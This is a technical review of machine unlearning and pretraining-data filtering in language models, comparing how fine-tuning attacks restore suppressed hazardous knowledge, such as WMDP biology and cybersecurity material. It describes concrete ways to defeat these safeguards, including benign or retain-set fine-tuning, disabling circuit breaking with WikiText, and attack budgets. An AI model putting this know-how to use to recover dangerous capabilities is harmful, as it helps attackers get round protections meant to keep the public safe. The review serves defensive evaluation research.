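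A toy experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that fine-tuning can restore unlearned text because unlearning makes the words unlikely without removing the link between them. They trained a model on lists of first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, and applied unlearning until the model never produced the pair. They then fine-tuned it on text that always stopped at "Anthony". This also raised the probability of "Mark" after "Anthony", although "Mark" never appeared in the new training text. After 17 steps of fine-tuning, the model produced the pair in every test if the original lists had contained it seven times, in 23% of tests if they had contained it three times, and never if they had contained it only once.

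In the same setting, training on lists of English women's names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and training on gibberish did so in 9%. Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better on related text. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* and argue that the form of the sentences matters more than the topic.

Their main evidence comes from TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. They applied unlearning to ten authors, then asked the model for an author's full name, given the place and date of birth. In one attack, they trained the model on other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born or what they did. These questions contain the missing names. In the other, they trained it on name questions about different authors, which have the same form but contain none of the missing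 names. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the other questions about the ten authors recovered none of their names, even when it ran for a long time. Training on name questions about different authors recovered the missing names within a few updates. Only an exact full name counted as correct, so guessing cannot explain the recovery.

Yoon and colleagues also reran experiments from BLUR, an earlier benchmark whose developers had found that training on text closer to the forgotten topic was a stronger attack. The more relevant training sets were larger, so they got more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues used equal steps and the best checkpoint for each set, most of the advantage disappeared. Training on lorem ipsum, a meaningless filler text, restored answers about Harry Potter roughly as well as training on passages about Harry Potter did.

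A failed attack with on-topic text is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed. In the TOFU experiment, the attacker's data contained the answers, but the attack still failed because the model had learned to block one kind of question. Testers should vary the format of the training data as well as its subject, and score checkpoints throughout the run, since recovery can peak early and then decline. Hu and colleagues saw such a decline after 40 steps in their own test on TOFU.

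### Training on some facts and scoring others

Deeb and Roger control the content of the attack more tightly. They collect facts that can't be inferred from one another, apply unlearning to all of them, then fine-tune the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. For example, knowing when Juan Carlos I became king of Spain doesn't help date the release of Pac-Man. So if accuracy on the held-out facts rises, the knowledge was probably still in the weights.

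The tests used dates of twentieth-century events, questions from separate categories of MMLU, and a reduced version of WMDP. The full WMDP was unsuitable because many of its questions rely on the same information. Removing near-duplicates and questions that tested a common skill left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. Each test trained the model on 628 of these and scored it on the other 157. Unlearning used the facts written as plain sentences, while the attack and the scoring used multiple-choice questions. Each result is the best from six learning rates over six epochs, averaged over two random splits.

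The model was Llama 3 8B, and they tested three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient difference (which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set) and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. To summarise the results they used

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after the attack}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same attack}}$$

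For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88% for every method, counting only versions that lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on the retain set. Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%, accuracy on the forgotten dates was still high after the attack.

The recovery rate somewhat overstates recovery because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 65%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of 57.2%. Guessing would score 25%, so the fine-tuned model has about 80% of the original's margin over guessing. This is still a poor result for methods that are supposed to remove knowledge.

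Two control experiments make the test more credible. In the first, Deeb and Roger generated names and birth years at random, which ensured that the facts were independent, and attacked a model that had never seen them. Its accuracy on the held-out birthdays never exceeded 31.2%. Since that is the best result from many settings on a few hundred questions, much of the excess over 25% may be luck. The second control checked that the attack finds knowledge known to be present. Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some of the birthdays. Accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%, and the attack quickly brought it back to 83%.

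The one encouraging result also came from the birthdays. Some unlearning methods do seem to remove facts that were inserted by fine-tuning. RMU still did badly, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. Guessing alone gives about 25% if the original model scores close to 100%, so these two methods left little of the knowledge in place. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. They had only one dataset of this kind, and its first version hid the effect because some names appeared twice with different birthdays. With those duplicates, the attack did recover the information. If the corrected result is general, tests such as TOFU, which also insert their facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more durable than it would be for knowledge from pretraining.

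Deeb and Roger also tried their attack on RepNoise, using data its developers had applied the defence to. When they searched widely enough over learning rates and epochs, the defended model did as well on the held-out part of the data as the original model did after fine-tuning.

The test requires independent facts, so it doesn't work for skills such as programming, which don't divide into them. It could also miss knowledge hidden in many separate places in a model, because training on some facts would then not reveal the others.

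### Training on the retain set or on unrelated text

Fine-tuning gives the strongest evidence of suppression when the training data is unrelated to the forgotten topic. Fine-tuning on ten samples from the retain set raised the accuracy of Łucki and colleagues' RMU model from 29.9% to 61.6%, and a thousand samples restored the original accuracy of all three unlearned versions. These samples should not have contained the answers, because the retain set is designed not to overlap with the forget set. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) reports the same effect with OpenWebText, a collection of general web pages. Fine-tuning on it restored the biology scores of models unlearned with RMU and another method, LLMU, usually within 100 steps.

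Qi and colleagues found this weakness in both tamper-resistant defences they re-examined. Biology knowledge that the model had lost under TAR returned after training on the retain set. RepNoise failed after fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, which could not have supplied the harmful information that RepNoise was supposed to have removed.

RMU disrupts the model on anything that resembles hazardous biology, including its ability to spot a likely answer among four options. Fine-tuning might raise the score by restoring that ability without restoring any facts. But always choosing the longest option scores only 46%, so that strategy can't account for 61.6% by itself. The answer format also matters. Hu and colleagues easily restored an RMU model's performance on multiple-choice questions but could not get it to complete sentences about the same material.

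Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *From Dormant to Deleted* on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain from scratch for comparison. After they applied unlearning to individual images, the model classified about half of those images correctly. Fine-tuning it on the retain set alone, which contained none of them, raised that accuracy to nearly 100%. A model retrained without those images stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. The missing labels therefore could not have come from the retain set, so the unlearned model must have kept information that the retrained model never had. The effect appeared with many unlearning methods.

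### Subtracting what the attack teaches

The retrained classifier serves as a reference because it is comparable to the unlearned model, never saw the removed data, and is attacked in the same way. Even an attack that adds new knowledge can then be informative, because the tester can measure how much the reference gains from the attack and subtract it from the unlearned model's gain.

Suppose an unlearned model and a reference model never trained on the target knowledge both score 25% on a four-option test. The same attack then raises the unlearned model's score to 60% and the reference model's to 35%.

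$$\underbrace{(60 - 25)}_{\text{unlearned}} - \underbrace{(35 - 25)}_{\text{reference}} = 25 \text{ points}$$

The reference's ten-point gain can only have come from the attack. If the unlearned model also gained ten points from the attack, the remaining 25 points of its gain suggest that some knowledge survived unlearning.

The subtraction depends on the two models learning equally well from the attack, which requires the same size, architecture and general ability. If unlearning damaged the model so that it learns less than the reference, 25 points underestimates the knowledge it kept. If the unlearned model still knows the basics of the subject, it may pick up new facts faster, and some of the 25 points would then be new learning that retained knowledge made possible. The best learning rate may also differ between the two models, so the tester should search over settings for each and compare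 the best results. The reference must also never have seen the data. If it saw some of it, it relearns too, and the tester underestimates what the unlearned model kept.

Even if the models match, the points don't add up exactly, because the attack may teach a fact that the model already had. Assume that a model answers correctly when it knows a fact and guesses otherwise. A score of 60% then means that it knows 46.7% of the facts, and 35% means 13.3%. If the attack teaches facts at random, the share $r$ that survived unlearning satisfies

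$$r + (1 - r) \times 0.133 = 0.467$$

which gives $r \approx 38\%$. Simple subtraction gives 33%. The difference is small here, but it grows when the attack teaches more.

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* why the reference is needed even if the training and test data look separate. They made 2,000 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's invented authors. Phi-1.5, a small model, was released before TOFU existed, so it cannot have learned about them. Yet fine-tuning it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly improved its accuracy on the rest. The questions must share patterns that help a model guess. Without a reference, a tester who attacked an unlearned model this way might have mistaken the improvement for recovered knowledge.

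They conclude that existing tests can both overstate and understate how well unlearning works. They also attacked Zephyr models on the retain set and scored the result in two ways. Measured by the likeliest letter, the models' accuracy on WMDP's biology questions returned to about the original level. Measured by the likeliest answer text, it did not, and the gap was widest for models unlearned with NPO. The attack also needed fewer samples when its data had the same format as the data used for unlearning. (In reviewing earlier work, Feng and colleagues attribute the 62.4% for RMU to five samples from the retain set. Those samples came from the forget set, though ten samples from the retain set did almost as well.)

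This does not weaken the case against unlearning for image classifiers, because Siddiqui and colleagues had a reference model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten. Deeb and Roger's 88% figure is less certain, since they had such a reference only for the birthdays. Training on some WMDP questions could teach a model to prefer long answers, which would help on the others. The dates are a better test because the options are all years, so their length gives no clue to the answer. The birthday questions also ask for a year, and a model without the facts gained very little on them. Recovery on the dates was still at least 88%. It seems safe to say that these methods left most pretrained knowledge in the weights, though the exact share is uncertain.

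For hazardous knowledge, a reference has to be a language model trained without the dangerous documents. Filtered models make this possible.

### Methods designed to resist relearning

After these failures, researchers looked for unlearning methods that would withstand further training. Their proposals are based on different explanations of the weakness.

**Sharpness-aware unlearning**, proposed by Fan and colleagues in 2025, applies the robust-basin template to unlearning and treats relearning as a small change to the weights. The developer minimises the forget-set loss at the worst point within a distance $\rho$ of the released weights. This gives no guarantee once fine-tuning has moved the weights further than $\rho$. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combined the technique with several unlearning losses and tested the models with attacks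 like Deeb and Roger's. Recovery was slightly smaller in some settings, but the gains were inconsistent and often came with a loss of general ability.

**Layered unlearning** (2025) is based on the idea that relearning some of the facts removes a single block that covers all of them. The developer divides the forget set into parts and works in stages. The first stage unlearns part one while training the model to keep the others, the next unlearns parts one and two while keeping the rest, and so on. Each stage should create its own block, so that relearning one part doesn't unlock the others. Its developers found that this made several unlearning methods more robust to relearning on part of the data. They also found that fine-tuning on raw text was a stronger attack than fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Such results are also questionable as evidence of removal, because Deeb and Roger's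 test can miss facts hidden behind separate blocks. A layered model could therefore do well on that test with all the knowledge still in its weights.

**Weight-space regularisation** comes from Siddiqui and colleagues, who asked which properties of the unlearned classifiers predicted resistance. One was the distance $\lVert \theta_u - \theta_0 \rVert_2$ between the unlearned and original weights. The other was linear mode connectivity, which concerns the models on the straight line between the two:

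$$\theta(s) = (1 - s)\,\theta_0 + s\,\theta_u, \qquad 0 \le s \le 1$$

If the loss stays low along the whole line between the original and unlearned models' weights, the two models lie in the same low-loss region, and fine-tuning can easily undo the unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues' methods therefore push the weights away from the original during unlearning. They report that, in image classifiers, these methods resist fine-tuning better than any earlier method.

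The distance a model's weights move doesn't by itself show that knowledge is gone. SpecDef's rescaling of layers, for example, moves the weights very far without changing what the model knows. Distance is a useful guide only if the developer hasn't inflated it, so a method that trains for distance still has to be tested against the attacks.

In **UNDO** (2025), the developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then adds noise to the weights of a copy of the unlearned model. The developer then trains the damaged copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs, a procedure called distillation. The copy regains the abilities that appear in those outputs. Suppressed knowledge doesn't appear in them, so the copy should keep only whatever part of it survived the noise. Heavier noise destroys more of this knowledge, but the repair takes more compute, and with enough noise the developer is close to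 training a new model.

The attack on UNDO was fairly demanding, with 500 steps of fine-tuning at each of nine learning rates and only the attack's best result counted. In small synthetic tasks on language and arithmetic, UNDO's strongest setting resisted about as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data. Distillation was also tested without the noise. A model that had the knowledge was trained to imitate one that had never had it, and a few steps of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. Output tests alone therefore can't settle whether unlearning worked, because two models can give nearly the same answers when only one of them lacks the knowledge.

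Yoon and colleagues offer a simpler remedy for the weakness they found. They paraphrase the forget set into many sentence forms before unlearning, so that the model can't learn to block just one. In their experiments, this suppressed relearning from benign data and made unlearning faster. However, they tested it on facts inserted by fine-tuning, which are probably easier to remove.

### Minor components

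To find where unlearning is weak, Xiao and colleagues applied principal component analysis to a model's activations on the forget set. This method finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change there. Unlearning changed the activations little along the minor directions, but relearning reversed a much smaller share of that change.

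Their theory gives a formula for the share of the change along direction $k$ that an attacker recovers:

$$\text{recovery}_k \approx 1 - \exp(-a\, \sigma_k^2\, T)$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T$ the number of attack steps and $a$ a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 90% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same attack reverses only about 2%. Dominant directions reflect what the texts have in common, so any similar text pushes the activations back along them.

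Minor component unlearning (MCU) removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing an unlearning loss such as RMU's, so that training acts on the minor directions. Xiao and colleagues used it with two other recent techniques, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking is an alternative loss that makes some of the model's internal outputs perpendicular to their original values, and CIR removes dominant directions from the gradients. They attacked the models by training them on 80% of the facts and testing them on the other 20%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP's cybersecurity questions are typical. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU.

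| Method | MMLU | Before attack | After attack | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.0 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 22.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% | 11.6 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% | 28.4 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% | 17.0 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 5.7 |

The best combination keeps accuracy after the attack close to random guessing and loses almost no general ability, a far better result than plain RMU's. But MCU depends on CIR. When added to RMU alone, it lowered accuracy after the attack only from 54.6% to 53.9%. Xiao and colleagues also found some evidence for the proposed mechanism. When they removed 32 random directions instead of the 32 dominant ones, accuracy after the attack was 37.6%, no better than without MCU.

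The formula gives reason for caution because it predicts that an attacker who trains a hundred times longer will recover as much along the minor direction as along the dominant one. Xiao and colleagues also argue that even unlimited training would not reliably produce recovery along minor directions, because the useful gradients there cancel out across a batch. But their theory treats the model as nearly linear, which is a strong simplification for a long attack, and longer attacks have broken other defences that held at first.

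### Comparing methods at matched forget accuracy

Xiao and colleagues emphasise the last column of the table, the rise in score after the attack, but this depends on each model's score before the attack. Adding MCU to MLP Breaking and CIR cut the rise from 17.0 to 5.7 points. About half of that 11.3-point reduction comes from a lower score after the attack (31.6% instead of 37.2%). The other half comes from a higher score before it (25.9% instead of 20.2%), which doesn't benefit the defender.

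The model without MCU also started below the 25% expected from guessing, so some of its 17-point rise was only a return to chance, which doesn't help an attacker. A method that does nothing can even look perfect on this measure, as did the models in the TRIAGE experiments that hardly changed.

For a fair comparison, the tester would first adjust the strength of each method until all the models have the same accuracy on the forget set and about the same general ability. If every model starts at 26% on the forget set and scores 64% on MMLU, the tester can directly compare their scores after the attack. Xiao and colleagues' cybersecurity results don't meet this standard, because the forget accuracies range from 20.2% to 31.7%. Their biology results come closer for the best two combinations. Accuracy rose from 22.1% to 29.7% with MLP Breaking and CIR, and from 22.8% to 26.4% when MCU was added.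 The starting accuracies are nearly equal, and adding MCU left accuracy 3.3 points lower after the attack.

That is a small difference for a test of this size. The reduced WMDP has 785 questions in all, so a fifth of the questions on one subject is fewer than 157. At an accuracy near 30%, the sampling error on a single split is at least plus or minus seven points. The advantage of the combined methods over plain RMU is much too large to be due to chance, but the ranking among the best of them remains uncertain.

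It is also unclear what score would count as success. A score of 31.6% after the attack might mean that a little knowledge survived, or any model might reach it after training on the other 80% of the questions. Deeb and Roger's model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2%, though on different questions. To interpret a score this close to guessing, a tester needs to compare it with the score of a language model that never learned the subject.

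## Testing models that never saw the dangerous data

Making a language model that never learned a subject is expensive because it requires pretraining. In 2025, EleutherAI, with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained several such models on text filtered to remove hazardous biology. These models can serve as the reference that tests of unlearning usually lack. Filtering is also a safeguard in itself, and EleutherAI claims it withstands more than ten times as much adversarial fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training.

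### Why missing knowledge should be harder to restore

Łucki and colleagues could restore an RMU model's dangerous knowledge by fine-tuning it on five samples because most of that knowledge was still in its weights. If a model never learned the knowledge, the attacker has to supply all of it.

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal makes this more exact. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question that nobody could work out from the rest of the training data, $\theta$ the released weights, $D$ the attacker's data and $A(\theta, D)$ the model after the attack. A standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality, gives

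$$I\big(A(\theta, D); Y\big) \le I\big(\theta, D; Y\big)$$

No training method can leave the model with more information about $Y$ than the original weights and the attacker's data contain together. If the filter was perfect and the attacker has only harmless data, that total is zero, and the attack fails at every learning rate and after any number of tries. If a model only suppresses the answer, its weights already contain information about $Y$ before the attacker collects any data.

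Real filters fall short of this ideal because they miss documents, and because a model that knows general biology well may be able to infer some of the answers. The inequality also doesn't limit how fast a model learns from hazardous text once an attacker has some. So experiments are needed to measure how much protection filtering gives in practice.

### How EleutherAI filtered the data

The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. EleutherAI used Llama 3.3 70B to extract technical terms from 15,231 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, then used it to judge whether each term was relevant to biological risk. EleutherAI also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers. The blocklist flags any document that contains at least two of the remaining terms. About 92% of the documents in the main training collection pass.

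In the second stage, a classifier reviews the flagged documents. EleutherAI fine-tuned ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, on 198,184 labelled documents to estimate the probability that a passage is hazardous. EleutherAI removed a document if any passage scored above 0.0105, so even a document whose passages were all rated almost 99% likely to be harmless could be removed.

Training had two phases: 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers, reference works and instructions. EleutherAI calls the second phase annealing. The two main filters treat the phases differently:

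| Filter | Main phase | Annealing phase |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Blocklist alone, 8.42% of documents removed | Blocklist alone, 9.36% removed |
| Weak | Blocklist alone, 8.42% removed | Blocklist and classifier, 4.96% removed |

In the main phase, the weak filter removes the same roughly 34.5 million documents as the strong one. The filtered models repeat a little of the remaining text to replace what was removed, so every model trains on 550 billion tokens. All of the models have 6.9 billion parameters and the same training settings, so it is reasonable to attribute differences between them to the data. Filtering added less than 1% to the compute, even with both stages applied to all the text.

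EleutherAI chose to remove too much rather than too little. The blocklist includes ordinary terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". In two tests on labelled documents, 42% and 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless.

EleutherAI reports that the blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in its tests, but the share of hazardous web pages it missed is unknown. Most of the hazardous test documents were papers from the WMDP collection, which had also supplied the blocklist's terms, or versions of those papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The larger test added about a thousand hazardous web documents, but EleutherAI had picked these from documents that the blocklist had already flagged, so the blocklist could not have missed any of them.

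### Scores before any attack

EleutherAI measured hazardous knowledge with its two reduced versions of the WMDP biology test, the robust multiple-choice subset and the cloze version.

| Model | Robust multiple choice | Cloze | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

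On the 1,076 cloze questions, neither filtered model differs measurably from guessing. On the multiple-choice subset, both still score about ten points above chance. Some of that gap may come from hazardous documents that the filter missed, from inference, or from shortcuts that the subset still allows. General scores barely fell, even though the blocklist had removed about a twelfth of the documents. This surprised EleutherAI, which concluded that removing too little is a more common danger than removing too much.

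A filter might also lower the scores by removing exam-style text, leaving a model that has learned the facts but has had too little training on the format. EleutherAI checked this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on 98,764 harmless multiple-choice documents. On the robust subset, the unfiltered model's score rose from 43.6% to 45.6% and the filtered model's from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap stayed at about ten points, so lack of training on the format can't explain it.

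### The attack and its baselines

For the main attack, EleutherAI fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology forget set, which includes the papers behind the test questions. An attacker who wants a high WMDP score could hardly ask for better material. The settings were:

- two passes over the data, about 305 million tokens in all;
- 16 examples per step, each up to 2,048 tokens long, for up to 10,000 steps;
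- a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$;
- two runs with full-parameter fine-tuning and two with LoRA.

EleutherAI ran the same attack on the unfiltered model and on versions of it with circuit breaking, a 2024 method that had done best in an earlier comparison of tamper resistance. Circuit breaking resembles RMU. In outline, and in the same notation, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{D_f} \max\big(0, \cos(h_\theta(t), h_{\theta_0}(t))\big) + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{D_r} \lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\theta_0}(t) \rVert$$

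Circuit breaking makes the model's activations on hazardous text perpendicular to those of the original model, whereas RMU pushes them towards one fixed direction. Another term in the training loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. EleutherAI trained these changes as LoRA adapters at six layers. A second version added latent adversarial training, in which a simulated adversary disturbs the model's activations to draw out unwanted answers and the developer trains the model to resist.

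The circuit-breaking model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a small amount of fine-tuning. The filtered models also improved, but they still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model at the end of the attack. EleutherAI published the recovery curves as plots without listing the final scores, so the size of the remaining gap is hard to judge. Its criterion for success requires only that a filtered model stay below the unfiltered one, so a filtered model that climbed from 34% to 42% could pass.

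The same fine-tuning on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, gave the clearest result. Circuit breaking soon stopped working, even though the attacker had no hazardous biology text, while the filtered models' WMDP scores didn't change. The information argument predicts this, and the unlearning methods and tamper-resistant defences did worse in comparable tests.

EleutherAI also tried an attack with documents that the filter had removed. It took the 80,000 annealing documents its classifier rated most hazardous and compared them with the WMDP papers used in the main attack, after 150 million tokens of each. The papers raised scores more, especially on the cloze test. EleutherAI expects the difference would shrink for an attacker who had everything the filter removed.

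### Would a better attack have worked?

The attacks that defeated TAR used new seeds, a longer warmup and different learning rates. EleutherAI reports one learning rate for its main attack and doesn't describe a sweep over rates, schedules or seeds. It tried mixing WikiText into the hazardous papers, but this didn't help the attack. In a side experiment, warmup made the attacks more stable and slightly more successful, which suggests the main attack could also be improved a little.

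The description gives the same learning rate for LoRA and full-parameter fine-tuning, although LoRA works best at a much higher one. If EleutherAI did use $2 \times 10^{-5}$ for both, the two LoRA runs among its four were probably weak. Its plots show the mean of all four, so weak LoRA runs would pull the curves below what an attacker could reach with full-parameter fine-tuning. This would lower the unfiltered model's curve too, so the ranking of the models may well stay the same, but the filtered models' absolute scores could be too low.

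Filtering still seems unlikely to collapse the way TAR did. TAR made the model hard to train, and the attack succeeded once someone fixed the training, whereas filtering doesn't interfere with later training. The filtered model learns from new data much as any other model does. When EleutherAI fine-tuned on the harmless multiple-choice documents, the filtered model gained 7.6 points on LAMBADA, a test of reading comprehension, and the unfiltered model gained 9.7. A better-tuned attack would teach the filtered model the papers faster and could narrow the gap considerably, but there is no sign that the model already contains hidden answers an attacker could recover.

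WMDP scores may also exaggerate how much the attack taught the model. EleutherAI had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers with false information, hoping that a model trained on the false versions would be harder to attack. Training on them gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. Since the false papers should have taught few correct facts, EleutherAI suspects that biology-themed text helped the models exploit shortcuts in the test. If so, part of the rise after training on the real papers may have the same cause.

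EleutherAI lists the longest attack in each of ten other papers, and its own 10,000-step attack is more than three times as long as any of them. But counting steps overstates the size of an attack that uses small batches. At 16 examples per step, EleutherAI's attack processed 160,000 examples, while Qi and colleagues' 1,000 steps at batch size 64 processed 64,000. A longer test also doesn't prove that a model is more durable, since many of the earlier attacks had succeeded long before they ended. The best evidence for the claimed tenfold advantage comes from the circuit-breaking models, which EleutherAI attacked in the same way and which failed early.

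EleutherAI says its results are only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, and that other kinds of tampering would probably be more effective. It released the models and invited others to look for cases where filtering is less resistant than its own experiments suggest.

### What filtering doesn't prevent

Models trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information when it is in the prompt. EleutherAI took 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers and had Claude write a multiple-choice question about each. When the prompt contained only the question (closed-book), the filtered models scored close to chance. When it also contained the abstract (open-book), they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

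Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted the open-book questions, because circuit breaking disrupts the model whenever it processes hazardous biology, including text in the prompt. But no model resisted an attacker who fine-tuned it first and then supplied the abstract, probably because fine-tuning disables circuit breaking and the abstract provides the knowledge that filtering removed. Fine-tuning on WikiText alone disabled circuit breaking on the unfiltered model, so the attacker may not need any hazardous text for fine-tuning.

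How much this matters depends on the task. EleutherAI points out that someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model's help. That is a fair point when a single abstract answers the question. But a model might help much more when someone needs to combine twenty difficult papers, and the open-book test doesn't measure that.

Filtering also seems to do little about behaviour that requires no special knowledge. EleutherAI attacked two 1.7-billion-parameter chat models that other researchers had trained, one of them on text filtered to remove toxic and harmful content. After five passes over 3,900 harmful examples, the filtered model was only slightly more resistant than the ordinary one. It was also much more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. EleutherAI hypothesises that filtering works for precise facts from a small part of the training text,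 whereas a model can pick up a willingness to insult people or obey harmful requests from almost anywhere. The experiment supports this, but the models were small and the two filters differed in much more than their subject.

### The price of an attack

The fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or 34 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour. EleutherAI's entire contract for pretraining compute was $476,000. EleutherAI acknowledges that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can almost certainly run thousands.

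EleutherAI's case for filtering therefore depends on the cost of data. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on the WMDP datasets and tests, and EleutherAI infers that good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require experts. This estimate is loose because the $200,000 also paid for writing and checking the questions, which an attacker doesn't need, and the papers in the forget set came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. But WMDP is a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous data, which may be much harder to find or write. EleutherAI leaves open how the effort spent on such a dataset relates to the attack's success.

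Filtering one model also does little if an equally good unfiltered model is available. In EleutherAI's tests, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72.4% on the full WMDP biology test, against 52.8% for EleutherAI's unfiltered model and about 40% for its filtered ones. Someone looking for hazardous biology in a model of this size would do better downloading Llama than spending 17 hours on a filtered model. Filtering helps more when a developer's model is better than the unfiltered ones already available.

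### Larger models

Frontier models are much larger than the 6.9-billion-parameter models EleutherAI tested, and its experiments don't show how well filtering works at that size. It could plausibly get weaker. A more capable model may learn more from each hazardous paper that gets through, infer more from the biology left in its training data, and make better use of documents in its prompt. Longer training also needs more text, so the same error rate lets more hazardous documents through. But an unfiltered model of that size would know more too, so the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models, which an attacker has to close, might grow. EleutherAI lists larger models and scaling trends as future work.

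Large developers could supply some of this evidence. Several, including OpenAI for gpt-oss, have said they filter their pretraining data, but EleutherAI noted in 2025 that none had described its filter, the amount of data removed or the measured effect on the model. An outsider who attacks such a model and finds that it knows little biology would need an unfiltered counterpart to tell how much of that is due to the filter.

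### Filtered models as a reference for unlearning

EleutherAI's models include that counterpart. A researcher can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and use the filtered model as the never-trained reference. EleutherAI didn't set out to study unlearning, but it suggests this use, and its circuit-breaking experiment already makes such a comparison. After fine-tuning on WikiText, the circuit-breaking model recovered and the filtered model did not, so the answers must have come from knowledge that circuit breaking had left in the weights rather than from the articles.

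The comparison is less exact when the attack data consists of hazardous papers, and its two main errors bias the result in opposite directions. The filtered models probably saw some hazardous documents, which makes unlearning look more thorough than it was. The blocklist also removed a lot of harmless biology, which may make the filtered models slower to learn from the papers and lead the researcher to overestimate how much knowledge survived unlearning.

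EleutherAI released a model trained on data from a much narrower filter, which could help with the second error. This filter raises the classifier's threshold from 0.0105 to 0.5, so it removes only 0.94% of the documents in the main phase and 2.02% in annealing. The model has therefore seen more harmless biology, but probably more hazardous biology as well. Running the attack on both filtered models would show how much the estimate depends on the filter.

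EleutherAI's filtered and unfiltered models can only serve as a reference for methods that researchers apply to the unfiltered one. Xiao and colleagues, for instance, tested unlearning on Llama-3.1-8B, which has no filtered version, so someone would have to repeat their unlearning on EleutherAI's unfiltered model to make the comparison.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

A hazardous document that a filter misses can affect every weight in the model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov and colleagues, 2025) proposes an alternative called selective gradient masking. The developer sets aside part of the weights, $\theta_{\text{rem}}$, for the unwanted subject and leaves the rest, $\theta_{\text{keep}}$, for everything else. When a training document carries the label of the unwanted subject, the update applies only to the first part:

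$$\theta_{\text{rem}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{rem}} - \eta \nabla_{\theta_{\text{rem}}} \mathcal{L}, \qquad \theta_{\text{keep}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{keep}}$$

After training, the developer deletes $\theta_{\text{rem}}$ and releases the rest. The developer hopes that unlabelled documents on the subject will also mostly change the weights that already deal with it. Shilov and colleagues tested this with a synthetic bilingual dataset and by removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. They report that very little information from unlabelled documents leaked into the remaining weights, and that the method balanced removing the subject and keeping other abilities better than filtering did. The method requires some extra compute.

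They also fine-tuned the models to restore what they had removed, and report that their method was robust to this, unlike traditional unlearning after training. That is encouraging, but unlearning is a low standard, and a comparison with a filtered model under the same attack would be more useful. Synthetic languages and Wikipedia articles are also very different from the web-scale text on which EleutherAI tested its filter.

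Gradient masking seems to depend on being used from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to remove hazardous knowledge from already trained mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. The method, REX, adds new experts, trains them to take over the hazardous knowledge and then removes them. With gradient masking alone, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP after the new experts were removed. REX does better by also training the original experts to forget and steering hazardous text towards the new ones, but it needs a further step to clean up the knowledge that remains.

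The 68.4% isn't evidence against Shilov and colleagues' results, because they masked the gradients while the model was first learning the subject. In REX, the original experts had already learned it, and the masking rule prevents new updates to the protected weights without removing what they contain.

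## Standard attack suites and hyperparameter sweeps

EleutherAI attacked its filtered models at one learning rate, Deeb and Roger took the best result from six, and Qi and colleagues varied seeds and schedules. Each team also chose its own data, number of steps and measure of success. Their scores alone can't show which safeguard is more durable, because a low score after an attack may only mean the attack was weak. A shared attack suite addresses this by running the same attacks on every model.

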